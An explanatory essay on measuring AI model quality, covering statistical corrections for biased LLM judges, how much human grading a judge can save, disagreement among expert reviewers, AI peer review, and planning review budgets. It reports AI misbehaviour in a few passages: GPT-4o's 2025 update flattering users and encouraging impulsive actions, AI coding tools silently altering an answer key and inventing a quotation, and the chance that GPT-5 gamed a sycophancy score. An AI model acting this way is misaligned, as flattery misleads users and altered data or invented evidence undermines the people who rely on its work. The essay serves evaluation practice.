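The true score is 70%, so the corrected score is slightly less accurate than the raw one. The corrected gain over A is 25 points, but the real gain is 10.

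The developer can't detect this from the score. With this grader, a pass rate of 84.25% is consistent with any true rate from 57% (if all of B's errors are subtle) to 88% (if they are all obvious). To narrow that range, people have to grade some of B's own answers.

### Prediction-powered inference

Once people have graded some of B's answers, the developer can correct the automated score without estimating sensitivity or specificity. In prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, the developer measures the grader's average error on those answers and subtracts it from the automated score.

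Suppose the grader passes 84.25% of a very large number of B's answers. People grade a random 200 of them and accept 142, or 71%. The grader passes 171 of the same 200, or 85.5%, which is 14.5 points too high. Subtracting 14.5 from 84.25 gives an estimate of 69.75%. The estimate is lower than people's 71% because the grader's pass rate was slightly higher on the sample than on the rest, which suggests that the sample happened to contain better answers than usual.

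How far to trust that suggestion depends on how closely the grader's verdicts follow the human ones. A refined version called PPI++ therefore includes a weight, λ:

estimate = 71% + λ(84.25% − 85.5%).

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 uses only the human grades. PPI++ sets λ to the value that makes the estimate most precise. For System B, that value is about 0.57, which gives an estimate of 70.3%.

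In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compare these methods with the Rogan–Gladen correction. They prove that when the calibration set is a random sample of the answers under test, prediction-powered inference is more precise than Rogan–Gladen in large samples, unless the judge is perfect. PPI++ is more precise still, and no other standard method can improve on it for pass-or-fail grades. The table shows the 95% margin of error, in percentage points, that their formulas give for Systems A and B, assuming 200 human grades for each system and unlimited automated ones.

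| Method | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Human grades alone | ±6.8 | ±6.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±5.8 | ±12.6 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±4.6 | ±6.1 |
| PPI++ | ±4.4 | ±5.7 |

For System B, the Rogan–Gladen correction is about half as precise as ignoring the grader and using only the human grades. The correction needs an accurate estimate of the grader's specificity, which can be measured only on wrong answers. Measuring it for B to within 5 points would take about 370 wrong answers, and people would have to grade about 1,240 answers to find that many. They could measure B's true rate directly, with the same precision, by grading about 320.

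The Rogan–Gladen correction has an advantage when the calibration set comes from a different source than the answers being scored. Lee and colleagues point out that it requires only that the judge have the same error rate on right answers in both sets, and the same error rate on wrong answers in both sets. Prediction-powered inference requires the judge's average error to be the same in both sets, and that average changes with the share of right answers.

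A third system, C, shows the difference. It is right 80% of the time, and like A it makes three obvious errors for every subtle one. The grader passes 80.25% of its answers. With A's calibration data, the Rogan–Gladen correction gives exactly 80%, while prediction-powered inference subtracts the 5.5-point error measured on A and gives 74.75%. For the same reason, evaluators who use the Rogan–Gladen correction can add wrong answers to the calibration set to measure specificity better.

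Both methods fail on System B if they use System A's calibration data. Prediction-powered inference gives 78.75%, which is closer to the true score than the Rogan–Gladen figure of 85% but still almost nine points too high. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) proves that PPI++ doesn't solve this problem, because adjusting its weight so that one system's calibration data can serve for another turns it into the Rogan–Gladen correction.

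### Judges that are close to guessing

The Rogan–Gladen correction divides by q₀ + q₁ − 1, so it breaks down as q₀ + q₁ approaches 1. A judge that passes 70% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones has a sum of 1. It passes 70% of any set of answers, so its score contains no information about quality. If a judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.6, the formula divides by 0.2, which makes every error in the measured pass rate five times larger. In Chen and colleagues' simulations of such a judge, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

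Real judges can be this weak. Chen and colleagues used votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two anonymous models, to test how well two judges predicted whether users would prefer Claude Opus 4 or a rival. For one judge, GPT-5.2, q₀ + q₁ was 1.46 when the rival was Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 1.14 when it was Gemini 2.5 Flash or Qwen3-235B. These estimates are rough, because each uses only 41 to 49 votes, but they suggest that a judge's error rates can depend on the models it compares.

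The 90% intervals for Claude's win rate were 76 to 96 points wide on average with the Rogan–Gladen correction, which is little better than having no estimate. With PPI++ they were 27 to 30 points wide. The standard formula for a simple poll gives widths of about 24 to 26 points for the same number of human votes, so these judges seem to have added little or nothing to the human votes.

Lee and colleagues worked out how accurate a judge must be before a Rogan–Gladen estimate is more precise than human grades alone. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85%, even when the true rate is 50%, the most favourable case. At 90% each, the correction helps only if the true rate is between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, another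 set of chatbot comparisons.

### A correction that picked the wrong model

Fiedler tested what happens when evaluators reuse a calibration set on real answers. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the correct choice. Fiedler then compared their verdicts with the answer key.

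Gemma 3 answered 76.6% of the biology questions correctly and Qwen 71.8%, a lead of 4.8 points for Gemma 3. Mistral Large's raw verdicts instead put Gemma 3 behind by 12.7 points. The Rogan–Gladen correction, using error rates measured on Qwen's answers, widened that deficit to 33 points, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. The correction made the error much larger, and the confidence interval did not reveal the problem.

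In the example with Systems A and B, the grader's specificity changed, but here the main change was in sensitivity. Mistral Large passed 99% of Qwen's right answers but only 75% of Gemma 3's. Some of the right answers it rejected may have deserved rejection for bad reasoning, but under Fiedler's answer key every one of those rejections counts as an error.

Calibrating on each model separately helped only partly. The Rogan–Gladen interval for Gemma 3's lead then ran from −64 to 53 points. PPI++ estimated a lead of 14.9 points, but its interval of 5.9 to 23.7 still excluded the true lead.

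The problem was less obvious on the mathematics questions. The two models were almost exactly level, and the judge's error rates differed so little between them that q₀ + q₁ could have been the same for both. Yet Fiedler's corrected comparison using Qwen's calibration still put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points, with an interval that excluded zero. Finding no significant difference in q₀ + q₁ is therefore not enough to justify reusing a calibration set. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model, with confidence intervals, and making a weaker claim when those rates are poor.

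### How many human grades a judge can save

If people have to grade answers from every new system, a judge is useful only to the extent that it reduces how many they grade. In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove a limit on that reduction. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. With n human grades and an unlimited number from the judge, the best possible unbiased estimate is as precise as one from

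n/(1 − ρ²)

human grades alone. PPI++ reaches this limit. For System A, 200 human grades do the work of about 470, but for System B they do the work of only about 250.

The theorem's main result is that a judge no better than the model it grades can at most double the value of each human grade, because its ρ² can't exceed ½. Dorner and colleagues define such a judge as one whose verdicts match the human ones at least half the time, but no more often than the model's answers are right. An evaluator who would need 1,000 human grades without the judge still needs at least 500 with it.

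If a model is right 90% of the time, a judge that passes every answer agrees with people 90% of the time. A judge that meets the theorem's condition agrees with people no more often than that.

Suppose this model gives 100 answers, 10 of them wrong, and a judge misgrades 10 of the 100. At best, the judge catches all 10 wrong answers but also rejects 10 right ones. Then ρ² is 0.44, and each human grade is worth 1.8 human grades without the judge. At worst, the judge passes every answer, including the 10 wrong ones. It then saves no human grading, although it still agrees with the human grades 90% of the time.

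A high agreement rate isn't enough to rank models either. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with 90% agreement can overstate one model's score by 10 points and understate another's by 10, so only a gap of more than 20 points would reliably show which model is better. Ranking two models that are two points apart would require agreement above 99% on both, unless the evaluator knows more about the judge's errors.

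They also measured the possible savings on MMLU, which is an earlier version of the knowledge test that Fiedler used, and on MT-Bench, which tests chatbot answers. The factor stayed below two except when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MMLU it was often well below two. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a pass or fail helped, but the factor stayed below two for the strongest models.

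The proof depends on several assumptions, and each suggests a possible way around the limit.

The maximum factor of two applies only when the judge is no better than the model. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the maximum rises to four, and if it makes a tenth as many, to 20. A judge could plausibly be that much better where checking an answer is much easier than producing it, for example when it has a reliable reference answer. The actual gain can still be well below the maximum. In the two-system example, the grader makes fewer mistakes than System B, yet combining its scores with 200 human grades gives only about the precision of 250 human grades alone, because the grader misses most of the subtle errors.

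People also have to grade a random sample. In a revised version of the paper, Dorner and colleagues make explicit that they proved PPI++ is the best method only for evaluations that don't choose samples adaptively. An evaluator could instead send people the answers that are hardest for the judge. Sampling separately from different groups of questions is simpler, but in the paper's tests it rarely brought the factor above two for the strongest models.

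Finally, *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) drops the requirement that the estimate be unbiased, meaning right on average over many repetitions. Its method estimates the true rate and the judge's error rates together, but keeps the error rates within ranges calculated from the human-graded sample. This makes the estimate steadier when there are few human grades, but biases it if the true error rates fall outside those ranges.

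The method reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with the alternatives. Grouping answers by the judge's confidence and treating each group separately reduced it by up to about 30%. A 30% reduction is equivalent to collecting roughly 43% more human grades, which is useful but doesn't remove the need for them.

All these methods treat the human grades as the truth. If people miss subtle errors too, the corrected score will include their mistakes.

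### What 50 agreements out of 50 prove

Many evaluators check a judge on a small sample and report how often it agreed with a person. The German company regenold did this after its 2026 EU AI Act Q&A Challenge, in which eight AI systems answered 110 questions about the European Union's AI law. The judge, GPT-5.4, decided whether each answer met up to five criteria and whether its tone was suitable. A human reviewer then checked 50 of these decisions and agreed with all of them, which *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) calls "excellent calibration".

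With 50 agreements out of 50, the true disagreement rate could still be as high as about 6%, by the rule of three. The result also depended on luck. The judge had graded everything three times, and in two of the 50 cases it gave two passes and one fail. The sample happened to include a pass in both cases. If it had included the fails instead, agreement would have been 48 out of 50.

The larger problem is that the sample the reviewer saw deliberately included many cases that the judge had failed or found difficult. Of the 50 decisions, 24 came from cases that the judge had failed on all three runs. Agreement on those shows that the judge rarely rejects good work, but it can't reveal false passes because none of them were passes. Another 15 decisions concerned tone, which almost every answer in the challenge passed.

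That leaves at most 11 decisions in which the judge passed an answer on a point of law. Finding no mistakes in 11 such decisions is compatible with an error rate of up to 24% on decisions of this kind.

The three best systems each met about 95% of the criteria according to the judge. If 24% of the passes were wrong, the true figure would be about 73%, close to the 71.5% that the judge gave the weakest system. There is no particular reason to think the judge was that lenient, and clear criteria probably made its task easier. But the check can't rule it out, let alone rank systems that are 0.3 points apart. A reviewer would have to check about 60 of the judge's passes on points of law, and find no mistakes, to show that fewer than 5% were wrong, or about 300 to show that fewer than 1% were.

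Even then, the check would cover only the written criteria. Virgolin and colleagues acknowledge that an answer can meet every criterion and still contain a false claim that the judge doesn't detect. A reviewer who checks the judge one criterion at a time would agree that the answer met each one, but a company that relied on the answer could break the law.

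## What careful human reviewers catch and miss

A person who checks an answer against one written criterion at a time does much the same job as an LLM judge, but more slowly. A skilled reviewer can also catch faults that no criterion covers. An airline supervisor, for example, knows what a help desk is for and would count a wrong departure time as a fault even if the rubric didn't mention it. A reviewer can also object to something without having a category for it and then investigate, as Marius Buleandra did with a nine-point gain when a software defect had caused much of it.

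Reviewers often need to go back to the original material. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) examines how well six AI models guess an author's age. AI tools that helped with its coding and analysis altered an answer key without notice and invented a quotation as evidence. A program that compared the results with the altered key would have found nothing wrong. Manual checking caught both errors, though nobody knows how many others it missed.

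### The GPT-4o release

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company tested such updates. Offline evaluations covered mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. Safety evaluations mostly covered harm by malicious users. Experienced model designers talked to each candidate in what the company calls "vibe checks". OpenAI then gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test and recorded their ratings, preferences and usage.

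OpenAI's offline evaluations of the model generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), cites four employees who said that these users were also more likely to come back daily. But some of the expert testers felt the model behaved slightly oddly. OpenAI followed the measurements over the testers' impression and released the model.

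The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained immediately that the model flattered them. When one asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, the model replied that the idea "has potential". OpenAI found that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday the company changed the model's hidden instructions, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

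Some people missed the fault too, since users in the A/B test preferred the model. They were judging replies to their own messages, and many people enjoy hearing that they are right. *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) quotes the AI researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training. The A/B test was therefore a poor check on sycophancy, because it rewarded some of the same behaviour that the training had encouraged.

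The expert testers judged the model against a different standard. They knew the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, which discourages sycophancy. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. But three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal finding.

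Nobody turned the concern into a measurement before the release. A tester could have sent fifty bad business plans to the old and new versions and counted how often each praised them, which would have given OpenAI a number to weigh against the good results. Its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, and OpenAI was still working on one.

Lambert thinks researchers and engineers naturally trust measurements over gut feelings, and estimates that OpenAI had something like hundreds of signals to consider. Their caution about gut feelings is defensible, because models often seem odd in ways that are hard to pin down. OpenAI did not say how often its testers had felt uneasy about releases that turned out well. Suppose testers notice every bad model but also find 30% of good ones slightly off. If 5% of candidates are bad, only about 15% of the testers' warnings will be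 right. That would justify investigating each warning, but not cancelling every release that prompts one.

OpenAI said afterwards that it would treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a release. It would act on testers' impressions if necessary, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, add sycophancy tests and consider an early trial for users who wanted to give feedback. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the affair, had said that the company would give long-term satisfaction more weight in feedback.

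By August 2025 OpenAI had a sycophancy score, and its *GPT-5 System Card* reports 0.145 for the most recent GPT-4o and 0.052 for GPT-5's main model, a reduction of 64%. OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so GPT-5 might have learned to score well without becoming less sycophantic. But sycophancy also fell in early tests on real traffic, by 69% for free users and 75% for paying ones, which makes that less likely.

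### How much reviewers disagree

The GPT-4o testers were right, but a reviewer's impression is useful as evidence only if other competent reviewers would tend to share it. Qualified graders can differ widely. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Hufeld in which 23 graders marked the same 15 German law exams on a scale from 0 to 18, with 4 as the pass mark. The highest and lowest grades for each exam were 6.47 points apart on average.

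The gap between the highest and lowest of 23 grades exaggerates the usual disagreement. If the grades roughly follow a bell curve, two graders chosen at random would differ by about two points. In BenGER, three reviewers graded each of 45 solutions to legal problems without knowing who or what had written them, and their highest and lowest grades were 5.2 points apart on average. By the same calculation, two BenGER reviewers would typically differ by about 3.5 points, so they disagreed more than the 23 graders did, even though the gap between their extremes was smaller than Hufeld's. Three reviewers are less likely than 23 to include an extreme one.

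Experts also disagree about business advice. In *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), 47 experts wrote 413 questions based on cases they had worked on, and two experts graded each answer from six AI models. The correlation between the two experts' scores was only 0.29 when they used a rubric, and 0.52 when they checked answers against a list of requirements written for each question. A checklist makes reviewers more consistent because they all look for the same things, but a reviewer who only fills in the checklist won't look for faults that its author didn't anticipate.

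Individual grades can be unreliable even when the averages are stable. The ten strictest experts and the ten most lenient ranked the models in almost the same order. About 100 of the 413 questions would have been enough to establish that order at a conventional level of statistical significance.

The experts spent more than 4,000 hours grading answers. Grading all six answers to a question took about five hours, or 50 minutes per answer. The answers averaged about 7,500 words, which take half an hour to read at 250 words a minute. That leaves 20 minutes to check five to ten requirements, give five rubric scores and decide on a ranking. At this pace, adding one new model would take almost 700 hours. Arnal and colleagues point out that they would also gradually lose access to the original experts.

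A reviewer who has read five such answers may well read the sixth less carefully. Anthropic lists fatigue among the limits of reading transcripts, though it gives no figures. EuroExec shuffled the order of the answers, which stops fatigue from consistently penalising one model, but tired reviewers can still miss faults.

Reviewers without specialist knowledge cost less to hire, but they will miss different things. A general rater can confirm that a German redundancy plan mentions the works council, the body that represents employees, but it may take someone who has managed redundancies there to notice that the consultation comes too late. The A/B test of GPT-4o showed that even a large number of ordinary users can approve work that experts doubt.

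### Whether an AI judge can replace a reviewer

If human reviewers disagree this much, it is unfair to expect an LLM judge to match any one of them exactly. Nagl and colleagues instead tested whether the judge agrees with a group of reviewers as well as the group's own members do. They gave their main judge, GPT-5.4-mini, the task, a reference solution and a detailed German grading rubric. On a typical solution, its score was 10.8 points from the reviewers' average on a 100-point scale. Given the spread of the reviewers' own scores, a fourth reviewer would probably have been about 13 points away, so by this measure the judge did at least as well as another person.

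They also used a stricter test devised by Calderon and colleagues. For each reviewer, the test checks whether the judge agrees with the other reviewers about as well as that person does. The judge gets some leeway because it is cheaper. To pass, it must match at least half of the reviewers, with statistically convincing evidence for each match.

On human-written solutions, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Opus 4.7 each matched three of the five reviewers and passed. Four other judges failed, two of them one reviewer short of passing. The result is very uncertain because there were only five reviewers. The 95% confidence interval for the share of reviewers GPT-5.4-mini could match is 15% to 95%.

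The judges did worse on AI-written solutions, which are what most evaluations need to grade. In a version of the test that compared everyone with the task's writer, GPT-5.4-mini matched three reviewers on human-written work and none on AI-written work. Part of this drop may be due to sample size, since only 15 of the 45 solutions were entirely AI-written and a match is harder to establish with fewer solutions. But the judge's correlation with the reviewers' average also fell, from 0.76 to 0.64, so sample size is probably not the only cause.

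In EuroExec, the judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, agreed with individual experts more often than the experts agreed with each other. The published rank correlations imply that two experts would rank a pair of answers the same way about 67% of the time, and the judge and an expert about 74% of the time. Arnal and colleagues still distrust the judge because its rubric scores were too high for the best models and too low for the worst.

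Exaggerating the gaps between scores can't by itself explain the higher agreement, because it doesn't change the order of the answers. But a grader could reach high agreement without reading the answers, by always ranking the six models in their overall order, with Claude Fable 5 first and Mistral Large last. The models' average ranks suggest that this grader would agree with an individual expert on about 70% of pairs, more often than a second expert would. A judge that knows which models are usually better could therefore agree with experts often and still miss a serious mistake in a particular answer.

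Human reviewers are sometimes wrong. To measure factual errors in GPT-5's answers, OpenAI used an AI grader that could search the web, and asked people to assess the same claims independently. The people agreed with the grader on 75% of the claims. When OpenAI examined the disagreements, it found that the grader tended to identify more factual errors correctly than the people did. Treating the human verdicts as correct would therefore have understated the grader's accuracy. However, examining only disagreements can't reveal errors that both the grader and the person missed.

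### Reviewing scientific papers

Scientific journals have long relied on expert reviewers, and recent studies disagree about how AI compares with them. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) compared AI reviews with well-paid experts' reviews that editors and authors had judged unusually good. They found the AI reviews better by every measure they could construct. They also cite research showing that human reviewers agree little with one another and miss major errors.

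Two earlier comparisons they discuss had conflicting results. Human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did on 119 articles in the medical journal BMJ Open. For 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, two editors who didn't know which reviews were AI-written rated the AI ones higher on five of seven criteria.

A well-written review can still miss an important flaw. Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, planted one methodological or statistical flaw in each of 200 published papers and asked four AI models to review them. The best model found 60.5% of the flaws and the worst found 17.0%. On the original papers, the models recommended major revision or rejection in 75.6% of reviews, and individual models' rates ranged from 17.5% to 100%.

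Hamroun treats these recommendations as a sign of low specificity, since the papers had already passed review at leading journals. That may underrate the models, because a published paper can still have faults and a second group of human reviewers might also have asked for changes. Similarly, when software maintainers reviewed human patches that their own projects had already merged, they accepted only 68%. The planted flaws are firmer evidence because Hamroun knew what the models should have found.

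### People and AI reviewing together

AI can save reviewers a lot of reading. OpenAI argues that evaluation flaws have recently become easier to find because models can inspect prompts, tests, code and transcripts at a depth and scale that used to be impractical. In its audit of SWE-Bench Pro, an automated filter cut the number of individual reviews engineers had to do from 3,655 to 1,430.

The engineers could have used some of the time saved to check a random sample of the 445 tasks that the filter had passed. If they had checked 60 and found no faults, that would have suggested that fewer than 5% of the 445 were broken.

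AI help can also mislead a reviewer. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), people had to decide which legal provision applied to content they were reporting under the European Union's Digital Services Act. Some received conventional AI explanations, while others used "evaluative AI", which sets out evidence for and against possible answers instead of recommending one. When the AI was wrong, people using evaluative AI chose the correct provision 28 percentage points more often than those given conventional explanations. An explanation that supports one answer can apparently stop people from considering the alternatives.

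The engineers who audited SWE-Bench Pro judged each task before they saw the AI's analysis, which gave them some protection against being swayed by it. They also passed disagreements and uncertain cases on for further investigation. An evaluator who uses this procedure should keep each reviewer's verdicts from before and after seeing the analysis. Comparing both verdicts with a later, more careful decision shows how often the analysis led reviewers to correct a mistake and how often it led them to abandon a right answer.

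### A review budget

Suppose an automated grader passes 10,000 answers and 1% of them contain the same subtle fault. Reviewers who read only the answers the grader failed will never see it. By the rule of three, reviewers would have to read about 300 randomly chosen passes to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. That would take 25 hours at five minutes per answer, or 250 hours at EuroExec's pace of 50 minutes.

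This assumes that reviewers recognise the fault whenever they see it. If they recognise it only 60% of the time, they need about 500 reviews. Two such reviewers who each read 300 answers have a 97% chance of finding the fault at least once if they read different answers, and a 92% chance if they read the same ones.

It is still worth having reviewers read some of the same answers, because this helps to show how much they miss. Suppose one reviewer finds 12 faults, another finds 10 in the same answers, and 6 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the faults the first one found, so a reasonable guess is that the second found half of all the faults. That would make 20 in total, including 4 that neither noticed. The true number may be higher, because the subtlest faults are often hard for both reviewers to see.

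Reviewers can find more faults by concentrating on answers where graders disagree. In the table, a second AI grader flags 500 of the 10,000 passed answers, and those 500 include 40 of the 100 faulty ones. The reviewers have time to check 300 answers and recognise every fault they see.

| | Answers | Faulty answers | Reviews | Faults found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Second grader objects** | 500 | 40 | 100 | 8 |
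| **Second grader agrees** | 9,500 | 60 | 200 | 1 |

They find nine faults, whereas 300 purely random reviews would find about three. But nine out of 300 is 3%, three times the true rate, because the sample contains so many disputed answers. To estimate the overall rate, the evaluator has to weight each group by its size:

0.05 × 8% + 0.95 × 0.5% ≈ 0.9%.

This is close to the true 1%, though partly by luck. The 0.5% comes from one fault in 200 reviews, which is also compatible with a rate of nearly 3% in that group. Reviewers who used their whole budget on disputed answers would find about 24 faults but miss the other 60. They should also read a smaller random sample of the failures to find good work that the grader rejected.

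Once reviewers have found a fault, a developer can write a test for it. Anthropic, for example, first improved its coding agent, Claude Code, through feedback from employees and outside users. It later added automated tests for concision and file edits, and then for more complex behaviour such as over-engineering. Such tests leave reviewers more time to look for other problems.

A test that covers only one side of a problem can create a new fault. When Anthropic built tests for web search in its Claude chatbot, it included questions that needed a search, such as the weather, and questions that didn't, such as who founded Apple. Testing only the first group could have produced a model that searches for almost everything. A test for flattery likewise needs good business plans as well as bad ones, or a model could pass by criticising every plan.
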